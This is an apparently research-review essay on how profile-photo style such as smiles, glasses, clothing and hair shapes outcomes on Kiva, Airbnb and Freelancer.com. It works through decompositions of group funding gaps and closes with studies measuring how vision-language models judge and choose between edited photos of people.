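For a smile, b is 0.298 and eᵇ is about 1.35, so the probability is 1.35 / 2.35, or 57%. A coefficient of zero would give 50%. The table shows the main estimates, then the range of probabilities across the study's three versions of the model.

| Feature | Coefficient (standard error) | Chance of being picked | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.298 (0.074) | 57% | 54–58% |
| Male | −0.385 (0.079) | 40% | 40–44% |
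| Body-shot | −0.191 (0.079) | 45% | 45–47% |
| Sunglasses | −0.430 (0.068) | 39% | 39–40% |
| Glasses | −0.244 (0.070) | 44% | 43–44% |
| Dark hair | 0.061 (0.053) | 52% | 52–54% |
| Older face | −0.009 (0.053) | 50% | 50–52% |

The results for smiles, sex, glasses and sunglasses are statistically significant in all three versions. The result for body-shots is no longer significant when the model accounts for participants' characteristics, and dark hair has a significant effect in only one version.

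Adding the model's coefficients together also allows comparisons between profiles that differ in several ways. A smiling man has a 40% chance of being chosen over a smiling woman, but a 48% chance of being chosen over an unsmiling one. These figures assume that a smile helps men and women equally.

These effects are small compared with differences between the faces themselves. In the 2021 experiment, participants picked some stock faces about 60% of the time and others less than 25% of the time.

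Editing a photo to make a woman's face look male can change the hair, brows and jaw at once, and some of those are style features. The 40% figure therefore measures the reaction to a set of changes that people associate with men, rather than to sex alone. Editing a smile is simpler, so the estimate of its effect is easier to interpret.

### How far the experiments apply to Kiva

The participants were people fluent in English who had given to charity in the past year, not Kiva lenders. In the 2021 experiment, their median age was under 30. About nine in ten answered the attention checks correctly, so carelessness is not a serious worry. But they chose between two campaigns, while a Kiva lender could choose from about 450 in an average week.

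The faces came from stock photos, which may look more polished than pictures taken by a loan officer in a market. Athey and colleagues compared nearly 200 generated images with a similar number of Kiva photos, using software to predict how viewers would judge the faces. The two sets' scores largely overlapped. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only the impressions the software can predict.

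The smile effect in the choice model is roughly consistent in size with the corrected Kiva estimate. A smile multiplies a profile's odds against any one rival by 1.35, which on a site with hundreds of campaigns would mean almost 35% more lenders choosing that borrower. The corrected estimate of $34.77 a day is 32% of average takings, while the highest uncorrected estimate is 14%. The match with the corrected figure could be a coincidence, because that figure depends on extending a curve well beyond the data. An effect this large would also be hard to reconcile with the small estimates from around the redesign.

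The Kiva records and the experiment give different results for age. In the Kiva records, borrowers whom the software classed as senior raised $57 less per day than younger ones, before any adjustment. Participants in the experiment showed no clear preference by age, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large one. Kiva's lenders may care more about age than the participants did, or older borrowers may ask for different kinds of loans.

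### Repayment and first impressions

Lenders lose money when a borrower defaults, so they would have a financial reason to prefer smiling borrowers if those borrowers repaid more reliably. Athey and colleagues trained models to predict which loans lenders would get back in full, and found that style features did not detectably improve the predictions. A model that gave every loan the average risk had a squared error of 0.047. Adding style features lowered the error to 0.046, a difference no larger than the margin of error, and adding every other variable in the records did not lower it further.

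That test is weaker than it looks because lenders got all their money back on 95% of loans, which leaves few defaults to predict. If the size of the loan, the country and the business don't help predict default either, the records may be poor at predicting it.

A narrower test that counted only defaults by the borrower is more informative. Using all the variables cut the error from 0.0058 to 0.0039, so these defaults were partly predictable, but style features alone gave almost no improvement, cutting it only to 0.0057. Oddly, an error of 0.0058 implies that fewer than 1% of borrowers defaulted, while the study's breakdown of defaults implies almost 4%.

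Lenders could still believe, wrongly, that smiling borrowers are safer. The model that linked smiles to trustworthiness, trained by Peterson and others on about a million ratings of artificial faces, also predicts other first impressions. Adding a smile to a generated face raised its predicted happiness and outgoingness about as much as its trustworthiness, and lowered its predicted dominance by about half a standard deviation. Glasses made faces seem less attractive and less healthy. Sunglasses made them seem smarter and happier, but less attractive.

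Looking trustworthy appears to explain little of the link between smiling and getting funded on Kiva. Using 1,496 photos from the site, Athey and colleagues estimated that predicted trustworthiness accounted for 7% of the link and predicted dominance for 5%. These shares may overlap because one impression can influence another. Both estimates also depend on an assumption that no data can test. For trustworthiness, the assumption is roughly that how trustworthy an unsmiling borrower would have looked with a smile must be no further guide to how much money they would attract.

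Most of the smile's effect therefore remains unexplained. Lenders may just enjoy looking at a happy face, or the model may leave out the impressions that matter to them. The results for glasses are even harder to interpret. In this small sample, borrowers with glasses raised more money than similar borrowers without them. But in the analysis behind the label correction they raised $8.58 less per day, and participants in the 2024 experiment avoided borrowers with glasses.

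## How much of the gap between groups comes from style?

Differences in photo style account for roughly 11–14% of the funding gap between men and women on Kiva, and for perhaps 30–47% of the gap between older and younger borrowers. These percentages come from splitting up the average gap, so the gap would not necessarily shrink by the same amount if men smiled more.

### Comparing two regressions

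A regression finds the weights that best predict an outcome from a set of inputs. If the only input is the borrower's sex, the weight on being male equals the raw gap, which is men's average daily takings minus women's. Adding the smile, the framing, the size of the loan and everything else on record changes that weight, because the other inputs explain some of what sex seemed to explain. *When Do Covariates Matter?* (Gelbach, 2016) shows how to divide the change among the added inputs.

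The larger regression is:

Y = a + bT + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + e

Y is daily takings, T is 1 for men and 0 for women, each X is an added feature, and e is the prediction error. Average both sides over the men, do the same for the women, and subtract. The constant a cancels. The errors also drop out, because the usual fitting method, least squares, makes them average zero within each sex when T is an input. This leaves:

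raw gap = b + β₁ × (men's average X₁ − women's average X₁) + β₂ × (men's average X₂ − women's average X₂) + …

Each feature's contribution is its effect in the full regression multiplied by how much the feature differs between the sexes. With a single feature, this is the earlier split into a direct part and a style part. With many features, researchers can add up the contributions of those that measure style. The equation holds exactly in any dataset, even if none of the effects is causal.

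### Why the order of controls matters

Researchers often add controls one at a time and note how much each one changes the gap, but the results depend on the order in which the controls are added. PyFixest's *How much do Covariates Matter?*, a tutorial for a statistics package, shows this with 4,165 wage records from American workers. In these records, men earned 0.474 log points more than women, or about 61% more.

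Adding ethnicity as the first control cuts the gap by 0.038, but adding it last cuts it by only 0.022. Education makes no difference if added first, but widens the gap by 0.014 if added immediately after ethnicity. The controls are correlated, so one added early also picks up some of the effect of those not yet added.

Gelbach's method takes every effect from the full regression, so the results don't depend on the order in which controls are added. It gives ethnicity a contribution of 0.023 and education one of 0.001. Including different controls can still change these contributions, because it can change the effects in the full regression.

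### The Kiva figures

Athey and colleagues applied the method to several types, using the software's labels. The figures below are in dollars per day. The last column is the raw gap minus the previous two columns.

| Type | Raw gap | With all controls | Style part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | −26.7 | −32.6 | −3.7 | +9.6 |
| Senior | −39.9 | −61.9 | −18.9 | +40.9 |
| Indian | −15.5 | +16.7 | −12.8 | −19.4 |
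| Attractive woman | +28.3 | +90.6 | +19.6 | −81.9 |
| Asian | +17.3 | −7.2 | −2.2 | +26.6 |
| Chubby | −2.4 | +24.5 | +2.1 | −29.0 |

Men's photo styles cost them $3.7 a day relative to women, which is 14% of the raw gap. Their other circumstances gain them $9.6 a day, so the gap would be wider if men and women matched on everything in the records.

Smiling alone could plausibly produce the part of the gap that comes from style. The share of men who smile is 44 percentage points lower than the share of women, so if a smile brings in $7.3 a day, one of the study's mid-range estimates, the difference costs men $3.2 a day. The study's lowest and highest uncorrected estimates would put that loss at $1.2 and $6.8.

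Style accounts for 47% of the raw gap for seniors and 83% for borrowers whose faces the software labelled Indian. With all controls, the borrowers labelled Indian raise $16.7 a day more than others, but style and everything else together outweigh that advantage. Because some contributions are positive and others negative, the 83% is not a share of a whole, and a percentage calculated this way can even exceed 100%.

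For two types in the table, style narrows the raw gap. Borrowers labelled Asian raise more than others, and their styles reduce that lead by $2.2. Borrowers labelled chubby raise slightly less than others, and their styles reduce that shortfall by $2.1.

### Two columns that may be swapped

The published table probably swaps the raw gaps and the fully controlled figures. When a regression has one input that predicts little, the standard error of its weight is close to the outcome's standard deviation divided by the product of the input's standard deviation and the square root of the number of observations. For the male score, that is 150.3 / (0.33 × 649), or 0.70. The table gives a standard error of 0.70 for the figure labelled as having all the controls and 0.80 for the one labelled as having none. The formula matches the "all controls" column to within 1% for all nine types, which would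 be very unlikely if those regressions really had that many controls.

Two other figures support the same reading. Athey and colleagues report elsewhere that men raise $30.2 a day less than women, and seniors $57.2 less than younger borrowers. Both gaps are closer to the supposedly controlled figures ($32.6 and $61.9) than to the supposedly raw ones ($26.7 and $39.9).

We shouldn't expect an exact match in either case. The $30.2 compares photos the software scored above and below 0.5 for being male, while the standard errors suggest that the decomposition used the scores themselves, which run from 0 to 1. If so, each figure in the table is the predicted difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1. This is reasonable for sex, because those scores cover nearly the whole range. But three quarters of the photos have a senior score below 0.04, so the $18.9 for seniors depends heavily on a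 small number of photos.

Swapping the columns leaves the style parts the same but changes the raw gaps. Style then makes up 11% of the gap for men and 30% for seniors, and everything else costs men $2.2 instead of helping them. The conclusions for three other types reverse. Borrowers labelled Indian would have a raw lead of $16.7, which their styles reduce. Borrowers labelled Asian would have a raw shortfall of $7.2, which their styles increase, and borrowers labelled chubby would have a raw lead of $24.5, which their styles also increase.

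So it is unclear whether style widens or narrows the gaps for these three types. But in both versions, style reduces funding for borrowers labelled Indian or Asian and increases it for those labelled chubby.

### One effect for both sexes

The Kiva decomposition assumes that smiling earns men and women the same amount. If it instead earned women $6 a day and men $12, the difference in smiling rates would account for $2.6 of the gap when valued at the women's amount and $5.3 when valued at the men's.

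With several features, the choice of which group's estimated effects to use can even change the sign of the part of the gap those features explain. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to hospital records. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's, though this difference was not statistically significant. Men's condition on admission added 2.1 points to their death rate under the effects estimated for women, but subtracted 0.7 points under those estimated for men, though the second figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

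Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one part of the gap changed sign in 27 of them, but only two of these reversals were significant at the 5% level. More flexible models produced more reversals.

Estimating one effect from both groups together, as was done for Kiva, avoids having to choose one group's estimate. But two groups can be pooled in many ways, and Quintero and colleagues argue that picking one is also arbitrary. A reversal seems unlikely for men on Kiva if smiling makes up most of the style part, because smiling would have to reduce the funding one sex receives.

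### Would the gap shrink if men smiled more?

Health disparities researchers use causal decomposition to address a similar question. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) considers why sexual-minority youth have a higher rate of suicidal thoughts than their peers. It divides the difference into the part that would disappear if they had the same parental support as their peers and the part that would remain.

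This approach doesn't require treating sex or race as a cause. Researchers need only consider what would happen if men smiled in their photos as often as women, not what photo a man would have posted had he been born a woman. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022), the approach is also better than standard methods at handling factors that lie between group membership and the outcome. On Kiva, for example, a borrower's sex may influence their trade, which may affect both their photo and their funding. Researchers can adjust for the trade as long as they have recorded it.

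Factors missing from the records, such as the wording of the profile, are a bigger problem. If smiling borrowers also tend to have better-written profiles, the part of the gap attributed to style includes some of the effect of the writing, and men would not gain that share by smiling more.

Equal smiling rates might not close the gap. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) lists three ways a feature like smiling can create one. One group may smile more often, may gain more from smiling on average, or may be better at smiling only when it helps. For example, if both groups smiled equally often, women could still gain more if they smiled only when it suited them while men smiled because a platform told them to. The part of the Kiva gap attributed to style measures only the difference in how often each group has a feature.

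Some of the controls are also questionable. Smiling narrows the eyes, but Athey and colleagues count narrow eyes as a type feature, so controlling for them may remove part of the effect of smiling. Their check that dropped other such controls doesn't rule this out, because it still controlled for narrow eyes.

Another control is the share of competing campaigns from borrowers of the same race and gender. Women seem to make up most of Kiva's borrowers, so men probably face fewer rivals of their own sex. Holding this share constant removes an advantage that men may have on the site. Athey and colleagues also broke the gap down more fully and found that market conditions overall narrow it, while loan details and men's other type features widen it.

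Random mistakes in the smile labels shrink the style part of the gap, because the regression attributes some of the effect of smiling to sex. The software probably also tends to label unsmiling women as men, which inflates the style part. Athey and colleagues did not correct the decomposition for these errors.

### Sorting features into type and style

How much of the gap comes from style also depends on which features count as style. Athey and colleagues treat "attractive woman" as a type, but they describe beauty as a product of both type and style, citing youth and smiling as examples. Software that rates attractiveness may respond to a smile or good lighting. If it does, controlling for attractiveness hides some of the effect of style.

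Hair is even harder to classify. The study's main text lists dark hair as style, but its summary table lists it as type. The table also lists moustaches, sideburns and fringes as type, although borrowers can easily change all three. Moustaches could matter a lot for the gap between men and women, because nearly all people with them are men. Moving moustaches to the style group would increase men's style part if lenders dislike them and reduce it if lenders like them.

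Some features on the style list reflect the borrower's business more than how the borrower chose to pose. Athey and colleagues count bottles and chairs as style, for example, but a shopkeeper can't easily photograph her shop without its bottles. If men and women run different businesses, some of the gap attributed to style may reflect their trades.

### A small part that is cheap to change

The part of the gap that comes from style, $3.7 a day, makes little difference to any one campaign. A man raising $100 a day would fund an $800 loan in eight days. With another $3.7 a day, he would finish about seven hours sooner.

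But most of the other causes of the gap are much harder for borrowers to change. A man can't change his sex to suit lenders, and he would need a different business to change his sector, but he can easily take a new photo. An unsmiling man could also gain more than $3.7 by smiling in his, because the style part is an average difference between men and women, which includes men who already smile and women who don't. If a smile is worth $7.3 a day, he gains all of that, even though the gap between men and women hardly moves.

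## Does style matter on other platforms, and equally for every group?

The split of the Kiva gap assumed that a smile benefits men and women equally. That may not be true on Airbnb. In *Serving with a Smile on Airbnb*, Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2025) followed listings over time and used software to detect smiles in hosts' profile photos. They estimated that a smile raises demand for a property by 3.5% on average. According to Columbia Business School's *Here's Some Advice for Airbnb Hosts* (2025), the gain was 8.7% for male hosts but not statistically significant for female hosts.

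An earlier version of *Serving with a Smile on Airbnb* reported different figures, with an average gain of 1.9% and a gain of 6.8% for men. Like the later version, it found no significant gain for women.

### How unequal returns change who benefits

When the return to a style differs between groups, the style part of the gap becomes:

(return for A × share of A with the style) − (return for B × share of B with the style)

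Suppose 70% of women and 40% of men on a rental site smile, and the two groups would otherwise average the same number of bookings. If a smile raised anyone's bookings by 8.7%, smiling would add 6.1% to women's average and 3.5% to men's, putting women 2.6 percentage points ahead. If a smile raised only men's bookings by that amount, smiling would add 3.5% to men's average and nothing to women's, so guests' preference for smiles would favour men even though women smile more.

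We can't tell which group a style preference favours just from how common the style is in each group. Differences in how much each group benefits from smiling also affect how the gap between them would change if a platform advised everyone to smile.

### Why a smile might help a host

Zhang and colleagues argue that a host's smile eases guests' uncertainty about what the room and the host will be like. They found that smiling helped more when guests had more reason for doubt, such as when the host was inexperienced or the property was in a high-crime area, and their online experiments showed the same pattern. Carnegie Mellon University's *Tepper School Study Finds Airbnb Hosts Who Smile Get More Bookings* suggests that men have more to gain from a smile because people tend to see them as less warm.

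Another Airbnb study gives only weak support for that difference. In *Do photos matter?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed 64,083 listings from ten US cities, using the number of reviews as a stand-in for bookings. Smiling men had about 5% more reviews than other men, and smiling women about 2.5% more than other women. Only the men's figure was statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that the effect differs by sex. But the difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error, so these data are compatible with an equal effect.

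Bai and colleagues also compared types of accommodation. In one version of their model, smiling was associated with 22% more reviews for hosts who shared the property with guests, and slightly fewer for hosts who rented out a whole home. This fits the idea that guests care more about a host they will meet. But when the model also allowed the effects of age, beauty and glasses to vary with the type of accommodation, the figures became 11% and 5%, and the difference was only marginally significant.

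Review counts are a rough measure because they build up over the life of a listing. The main model adjusts for price and amenities, but not for location or how long the listing has been online. In that model, a host being ten years older is associated with 36% more reviews, perhaps partly because older hosts joined earlier.

### Listing text and the racial gap on Airbnb

Airbnb hosts also choose how to write their listings. Athey and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Marchenko, who examined whether the writing could explain why minority hosts earn less than white men. She used software to score how positive each text was and how much opinion it contained. Location, property type and number of bedrooms explained most of the gap, and the scores made at most a marginal difference once she had accounted for these factors.

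On this evidence, most of the gap comes from things that are hard for hosts to change, such as the neighbourhood, rather than from how they write their listings. The result doesn't cover smiles or other features of the photo, though. It may also understate the role of the writing, because a host with a beautiful house has more to be positive about, and controls for the property would absorb some of the writing's effect.

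The racial gap on Airbnb has persisted. Zeng (2024) analysed all US listings from May 2015 to April 2023 and found that non-white hosts charged less, had fewer bookings and left the site more often than white hosts. Race mattered more in politically conservative areas. Differences in style could explain that variation only if hosts' styles, or guests' reactions to them, also varied with local politics.

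### Looking the part on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, people hire programmers, designers and other freelancers for small jobs. In *Look the Part?*, Troncoso and Luo (2022) studied 63,014 completed jobs that employers had posted there in the first half of 2018. These jobs attracted about two million applications.

The researchers wanted to know whether employers favour people who look suited to the work. Raters with experience in software or graphic design scored 3,000 profile photos for how well each person seemed to fit a job in the rater's field. The researchers then trained a neural network on these ratings and used it to score the other photos. The same face could look right for one job and wrong for another, as the correlation between the programmer and designer ratings was only 0.22.

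In another model, glasses and a computer in the shot were among the visible features that best predicted a high rating for looking like a programmer. Sex and race were also among the best predictors, and raters saw women as less suited to programming. For designers, the technical quality of the photo mattered most, and being a woman helped. The score for looking the part therefore reflects traits such as sex and race as well as style. In a separate test, Troncoso and Luo edited only the background and accessories in a photo, which made the same freelancer seem a better or worse fit.

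Freelancers who looked the part were more likely to win jobs. When the researchers added sex, race, age and beauty to their model of hiring, the coefficient on looking the part fell from 0.089 to 0.075, so these traits explain only a small part of the link. They also used the model to predict how often employers would have hired someone else if the winner had been a little less appealing or the runner-up a little more appealing.

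| Change | Employers who switch if the winner is worse | Employers who switch if the runner-up is better |
|---|---|---|
| Looking the part, one standard deviation | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Price, 5% | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Average rating, 0.27 stars | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| Number of reviews, 4 | 14.6% | 73.8% |

Troncoso and Luo conclude that looking suited to the job has about the same effect as a 5% difference in price. This is roughly right for the winner, but for the runner-up a better photo has only about 60% of the effect of the price cut. Both matter far less than having a few more reviews. The photo matters more when applicants have similar records, which is common on a site where the median freelancer with reviews averages five stars.

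Looking the part was a poor guide to quality. Its correlations with ratings, qualifications and the share of past jobs finished on time were all between −0.03 and 0.02. It also didn't predict better reviews for the job in question, once the researchers had controlled for everything else an employer could see. Ratings might not reveal modest differences in skill, because almost everyone gets top marks, but the records of late and over-budget jobs also suggest that looking the part is a poor guide.

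### Hiring with and without photos

Freelancers choose which jobs to apply for and how much to charge, so the site's records can't show that photos affect hiring decisions. Troncoso and Luo therefore ran an experiment with 399 students at a US university. In each of 14 rounds, a student chose one of ten fictional programmers to build a personal website. To encourage careful choices, the researchers promised to hire a real programmer for two of the students, based on their answers.

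Some students saw photos and others did not. For each combination of sex and race, half the photos showed people who looked like programmers and half showed people who didn't, so the researchers could separate a preference for that look from a preference for men or for a particular race. They also varied how far apart the programmers' reputations were. In the close version, programmers had 30 or 300 reviews and averaged 4.8 or 5 stars, while in the wide version they had 10 or 300 reviews and averaged 4.5 or 5 stars.

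On jobs priced between $100 and $200, students were willing to pay $14 more for someone who looked right for the job when the candidates' reputations were close, and $11 more when their reputations were further apart. Students gave little weight to looks when deciding whom to consider, and more when making their final choice from that shortlist.

Photos also drew students away from the programmers with the best records. When reputations were close, 72% of the programmers chosen without photos had both the higher rating and the larger number of reviews, compared with 66% of those chosen with photos. Adding photos lowered the share of choices going to the programmer who had been most popular in each round without them by about ten percentage points if that person didn't look like a programmer, but hardly changed it if they did. When reputations were further apart, Troncoso and Luo found no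 significant difference of this kind.

Looking the part may not explain the whole shift, because the photos also revealed sex and race. Race had a somewhat larger estimated influence on students' choices than looking the part did.

### Recommending the best freelancers

In a second experiment with another 425 students, everyone saw photos, and the programmers' reputations were close. One group saw no recommendations. For another group, the platform put a "recommended freelancer" badge on the programmer with the best reputation, and for the third, it put the badge on the top three.

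Students strongly favoured programmers with a badge, which led them to choose programmers with better records. But programmers who didn't look the part were still at a disadvantage. Looking the part accounted for 3.9% of the total influence on choices when no programmer had a badge and 3.6% when one did, a difference that was not statistically significant. When three programmers had badges, it rose to 4.9%. Students may have treated those three as a shortlist and then used the photos to choose among them.

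The size of that increase is uncertain. The group without badges did the same task as one group in the first experiment, where looking the part accounted for 5.3% of the influence. These two groups of students therefore differed by more than the apparent effect of three badges.

### Natural hair

Experiments on Black women's hair by Christy Zhou Koval and Ashleigh Shelby Rosette provide the clearest evidence that a style's effect depends on the job. *Black women with natural hair face biases from potential employers* (Reynolds, 2020) describes the first experiment, in which 480 people acted as recruiters and judged job applicants from their Facebook profiles. The applicants were Black women with straightened hair or natural styles such as afros, twists and braids, and white women with curly or straight hair.

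Participants rated Black women with natural hair as less professional and less competent than the other three groups, and were least likely to recommend them for an interview. They also rated white women with curly hair as less professional than white women with straight hair, but still more favourably than Black women with natural hair.

To rule out differences between the women, Koval and Rosette also showed two groups of participants the same Black candidate, with natural hair for one group and straight hair for the other. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reports in *Research Suggests Bias Against Natural Hair Limits Job Opportunities for Black Women* that the group that saw straight hair rated her as more professional and recommended her more strongly for an interview. An earlier set of three studies, *Hair penalties*, also linked Afrocentric hair to lower ratings of Black women's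 professionalism.

The experimenters then varied the industry, this time with MBA students as participants, according to CNN (2020). The students again marked down Black women with natural hair when recruiting for a consulting firm, but hair made no difference to their ratings of professionalism or interview recommendations when recruiting for an advertising agency. The researchers suggest that advertising is a more creative industry with looser dress norms. A further experiment gave the same results.

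These experiments show that changing a Black woman's hair can change how recruiters judge her. They are weaker evidence that the effect of a given style depends on the wearer's race, because afros and braids are not the same styles as a white woman's curls. Participants may have been reacting to the hairstyle, to the combination of race and hairstyle, or to how strongly the hair brought race to mind. In each case, a Black woman who straightens her hair to avoid the penalty may have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars.

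### Dressing for the photo

Clothes are easier to change than hair, if people can afford them. Dupas, Fafchamps and Hernandez-Nunez (2025), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, photographed six people in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. Each posed three times, in clothes and surroundings that suggested low, medium or high social status. The researchers asked 2,276 residents, most of them fairly poor, to rate on a ten-point scale how likely various things were to happen to the person in the photo.

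| Predicted event | Low-status photo | Medium-status photo | High-status photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord evicts them | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Police suspect them of burglary | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Community suspects them of stealing | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Someone invites them to a social gathering | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Clothes and surroundings changed together, so their effects on the ratings can't be separated. The ratings also measure how residents expect others to behave, which may differ from what landlords and police actually do.

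Athey and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that clothing and background affect a person's chances of getting a job interview. The 2025 version has less direct evidence on jobs. One job interview scenario varied whether the applicant accepted a free meal or a tote bag, not what they wore. Residents thought applicants who took the meal were less likely to get the job, presumably because it made them look poor.

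In another experiment, Dupas and colleagues tested whether people change their own photos when something depends on the photos. They photographed residents and offered them a second photo later, which gave them time to prepare. They told some residents that the photo would help decide who appeared in a documentary about the city. This increased requests for a second photo only among residents in the middle third of the sample by social status. Other residents who judged the photos ranked the prepared ones higher in status and thought the people in them less likely to suffer discrimination.

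The researchers' explanation is that the poorest people can't afford to improve their appearance and the better-off don't need to. If this is right, a platform that rewards good clothes puts its poorest users at a disadvantage they can't easily escape, even though clothes seem like a matter of choice.

### Why glasses help on some sites and hurt on others

Wearing glasses reduced support for borrowers in the experiment by Athey and colleagues, but on Freelancer.com, glasses helped people look like programmers. On Airbnb, Bai and colleagues found that men with glasses had about 9% more reviews than men without, and women with glasses about 22% more than women without. Bai and colleagues report that this difference between men and women is only borderline significant, but it is clearly significant when recalculated from their coefficients and standard errors.

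People may look for different things in each setting. Someone hiring a programmer may see glasses as a sign of intelligence, and a guest may see them as a sign of reliability. A lender choosing whom to help may care less about either trait and react instead to glasses making a face look less attractive. The kind of glasses also matters. Bai and colleagues cite research by Banerjee and others in which sunglasses made guests trust Airbnb hosts less and made them less willing to book.

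The evidence for this reversal is uneven. Only the lending experiment added glasses to otherwise identical photos and measured people's choices. The Freelancer.com result concerns raters' impressions, not hiring, and the Airbnb result could reflect other differences between hosts. If the reversal is real, the same feature can favour opposite groups on different sites. Glasses are more common among older people, so they would help older hosts on Airbnb and hurt older borrowers on a lending site.

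## Do AI systems that judge photos respond to style?

Glasses put lenders off in one experiment but seemed to help programmers and hosts on other sites. AI could make such reactions more uniform. A ranking system trained on one site's users picks up those users' preferences, whereas many sites can use the same general-purpose model to judge photos, and it applies the same preferences on each. Such models, called vision-language models, take images and text as input and answer in text. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that use them to choose what to click, recommend or buy, and which résumés to shortlist.

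Clothes, beards and glasses all change how AI models judge the same face, and giving a job candidate a more businesslike photo makes the models much more likely to pick that candidate. It is less clear how much any protected group gains or loses as a result.

### Changing one feature at a time

The most detailed test is *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 500 realistic faces that varied in age, sex, ethnicity and body type, all with a neutral expression and a white background. They then used an image editor to make about 50 versions of each face, changing one feature at a time. They checked 90% of the images by hand and found that 98% of those showed the same person with the intended change.

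Six open models, which anyone can download and run, judged the images by appearance alone. For each image, they had to choose one word from each of 25 pairs, such as competent or incompetent, honest or fraudulent, and wealthy or poor. Each model answered each question 12 times per image, with the options in different orders, because the order can affect the answer.

The shift score is the share of favourable answers for the edited image minus the share for the original. Suppose a model calls a man competent in 6 of 12 answers without glasses and in 9 of 12 with them. The shift is 75% − 50%, or 25 percentage points. The feature's overall score is the average shift across all faces and questions. If the glasses also reduced the "extraverted" answers from 9 to 6, the two shifts would cancel out in the average, so a feature can have effects even if its overall score is near zero.

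### Hair, beards, glasses and hats

To save computing time, Kolli and colleagues had the models judge only 34 of the edits. About 15 of these produced nearly 80% of the total shift, counting both rises and falls. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points for features of the head.

| Feature | Men | Women | Range across five ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full beard | +7.5 | not tested | +6.5 to +8.9 |
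| Thick-rimmed glasses | +4.8 | +4.3 | +3.8 to +5.9 |
| Sunglasses | +2.3 | +2.1 | +1.3 to +3.9 |
| Slicked-back hair | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 to +0.6 |
| Long hair | −2.1 | +0.6 | −1.5 to +0.2 |
| Mohawk | −2.1 | −0.5 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Messy hair | −5.3 | −6.9 | −7.0 to −5.4 |
| Cap | −0.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 to −0.1 |
| Beanie | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.5 to 0.0 |

Most features move the answers in the same direction for both sexes. Long hair and multiple piercings are exceptions. Long hair counts slightly against men and slightly in favour of women, while multiple piercings change the result by −2.3 points for men and +1.1 for women. Hair colour hardly matters for either sex. Among women, red lipstick has the largest effect of any change to the face, at +6.8 points.

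The differences between ethnic groups are also small. Beards, glasses and sunglasses all help African faces most. But the study tested whether each shift differs significantly from zero, not whether the ethnic groups differ from one another, so we can't tell which of these differences are real.

Kolli and colleagues generated afros, braids and headscarves, the styles most closely tied to race and religion, but none of these is among the 34 edits that the models judged. The test therefore can't show whether the models are biased against Black women's natural hair, as the human recruiters were, or how they respond to religious dress.

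### Clothes

Clothing style has the largest effects. Worn or distressed clothes lower the share of favourable answers by about 15 to 17 percentage points, depending on the person's age, and formal clothes raise it by 11 or 12. But the clothing images show the whole body, while the originals show only the head and shoulders, so these shifts combine the effects of clothing and framing.

Comparing two full-body images avoids the problem. Images with casual clothes score 4.7 points above the original for both sexes, so changing from casual to formal clothes raises the score by about 7 points for men and 6 for women. Changing from casual to worn clothes lowers it by 20 to 25 points.

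This comparison also weakens one of the study's main findings, that good clothes help older people about twice as much as younger ones. Smart casual clothes raise the score by 8 points for young adults and 17 for elderly people, but ordinary casual clothes already raise it by 2 and 10. Changing from casual to smart casual therefore adds about 6 points for young adults and 8 for elderly people. Most of the apparent age difference probably comes from showing the whole body. A similar finding for body type holds up better, since changing from casual to business clothes adds about 10 points for obese people and 5 for thin people.

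The size of the shift also depends on the question. Over all the edits, favourable answers rose by 24 points for "stylish" and 11 for "wealthy", but hardly changed for "honest", "loyal" or "trustworthy". The stylish and wealthy questions account for almost all of the average shift of 1.4 points, because the gains and losses on the other 23 questions roughly cancel out. It is reasonable for a model to rate someone as more stylish in better clothes, so the average shift is weak evidence of whether style would affect a decision about a loan or a job.

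### Do larger models react less?

Kolli and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that larger models react less strongly. In the table, size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The last column gives the share of judgements that moved by at least 25 points in either direction.

| Model | Size (billions) | Average shift (points) | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
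| Gemma-4 | 4 | +1.2 | 13% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7 | +1.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | +0.4 | 15% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | +1.9 | 30% |
| Pixtral | 12 | +2.7 | 23% |
| InternVL3 | 14 | +1.3 | 13% |

The smallest and largest models made large shifts in their judgements equally often. Gemma-4 is newer and smaller than Gemma-3 but reacted less, so something other than size must explain the difference. The same kinds of feature mattered most across the models, with clothing at the top. All six models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

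### Choosing between job candidates

Cherep and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked them to choose between people rather than describe them. In the hiring task, nine models each acted as a recruiting agent and recommended one of two candidates after seeing their photos. The researchers ran similar tasks with hotels, houses and products.

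The researchers started with 100 computer-generated people and asked an image editor to make each one more appealing for a job without changing who the person was. They then improved the edits over many rounds. In each round, a model chose between two versions and described what would have made it choose the other one, and the editor used this feedback to produce a new version. They tried three ways of running this process.

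The three methods made much the same changes. They replaced casual and athletic clothes with business suits, and plain backgrounds with offices or city skylines. The editor cropped full-body shots to the waist or shoulders and added smiles, glasses and direct eye contact. One method also removed sunglasses, restyled hair and replaced traditional dress with suits. A model used to improve photos for hiring can therefore remove signs of a person's culture without being instructed to.

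In the main test, each pair of photos showed two different people. The table gives the average chance that each version was chosen when paired with another version, so the three rates add up to about 150%. The ranges cover the three editing methods and, in the first row, the nine models.

| Who chose | Original | First edit | Final edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all four tasks | 22–34% | 50–61% | 65–76% |
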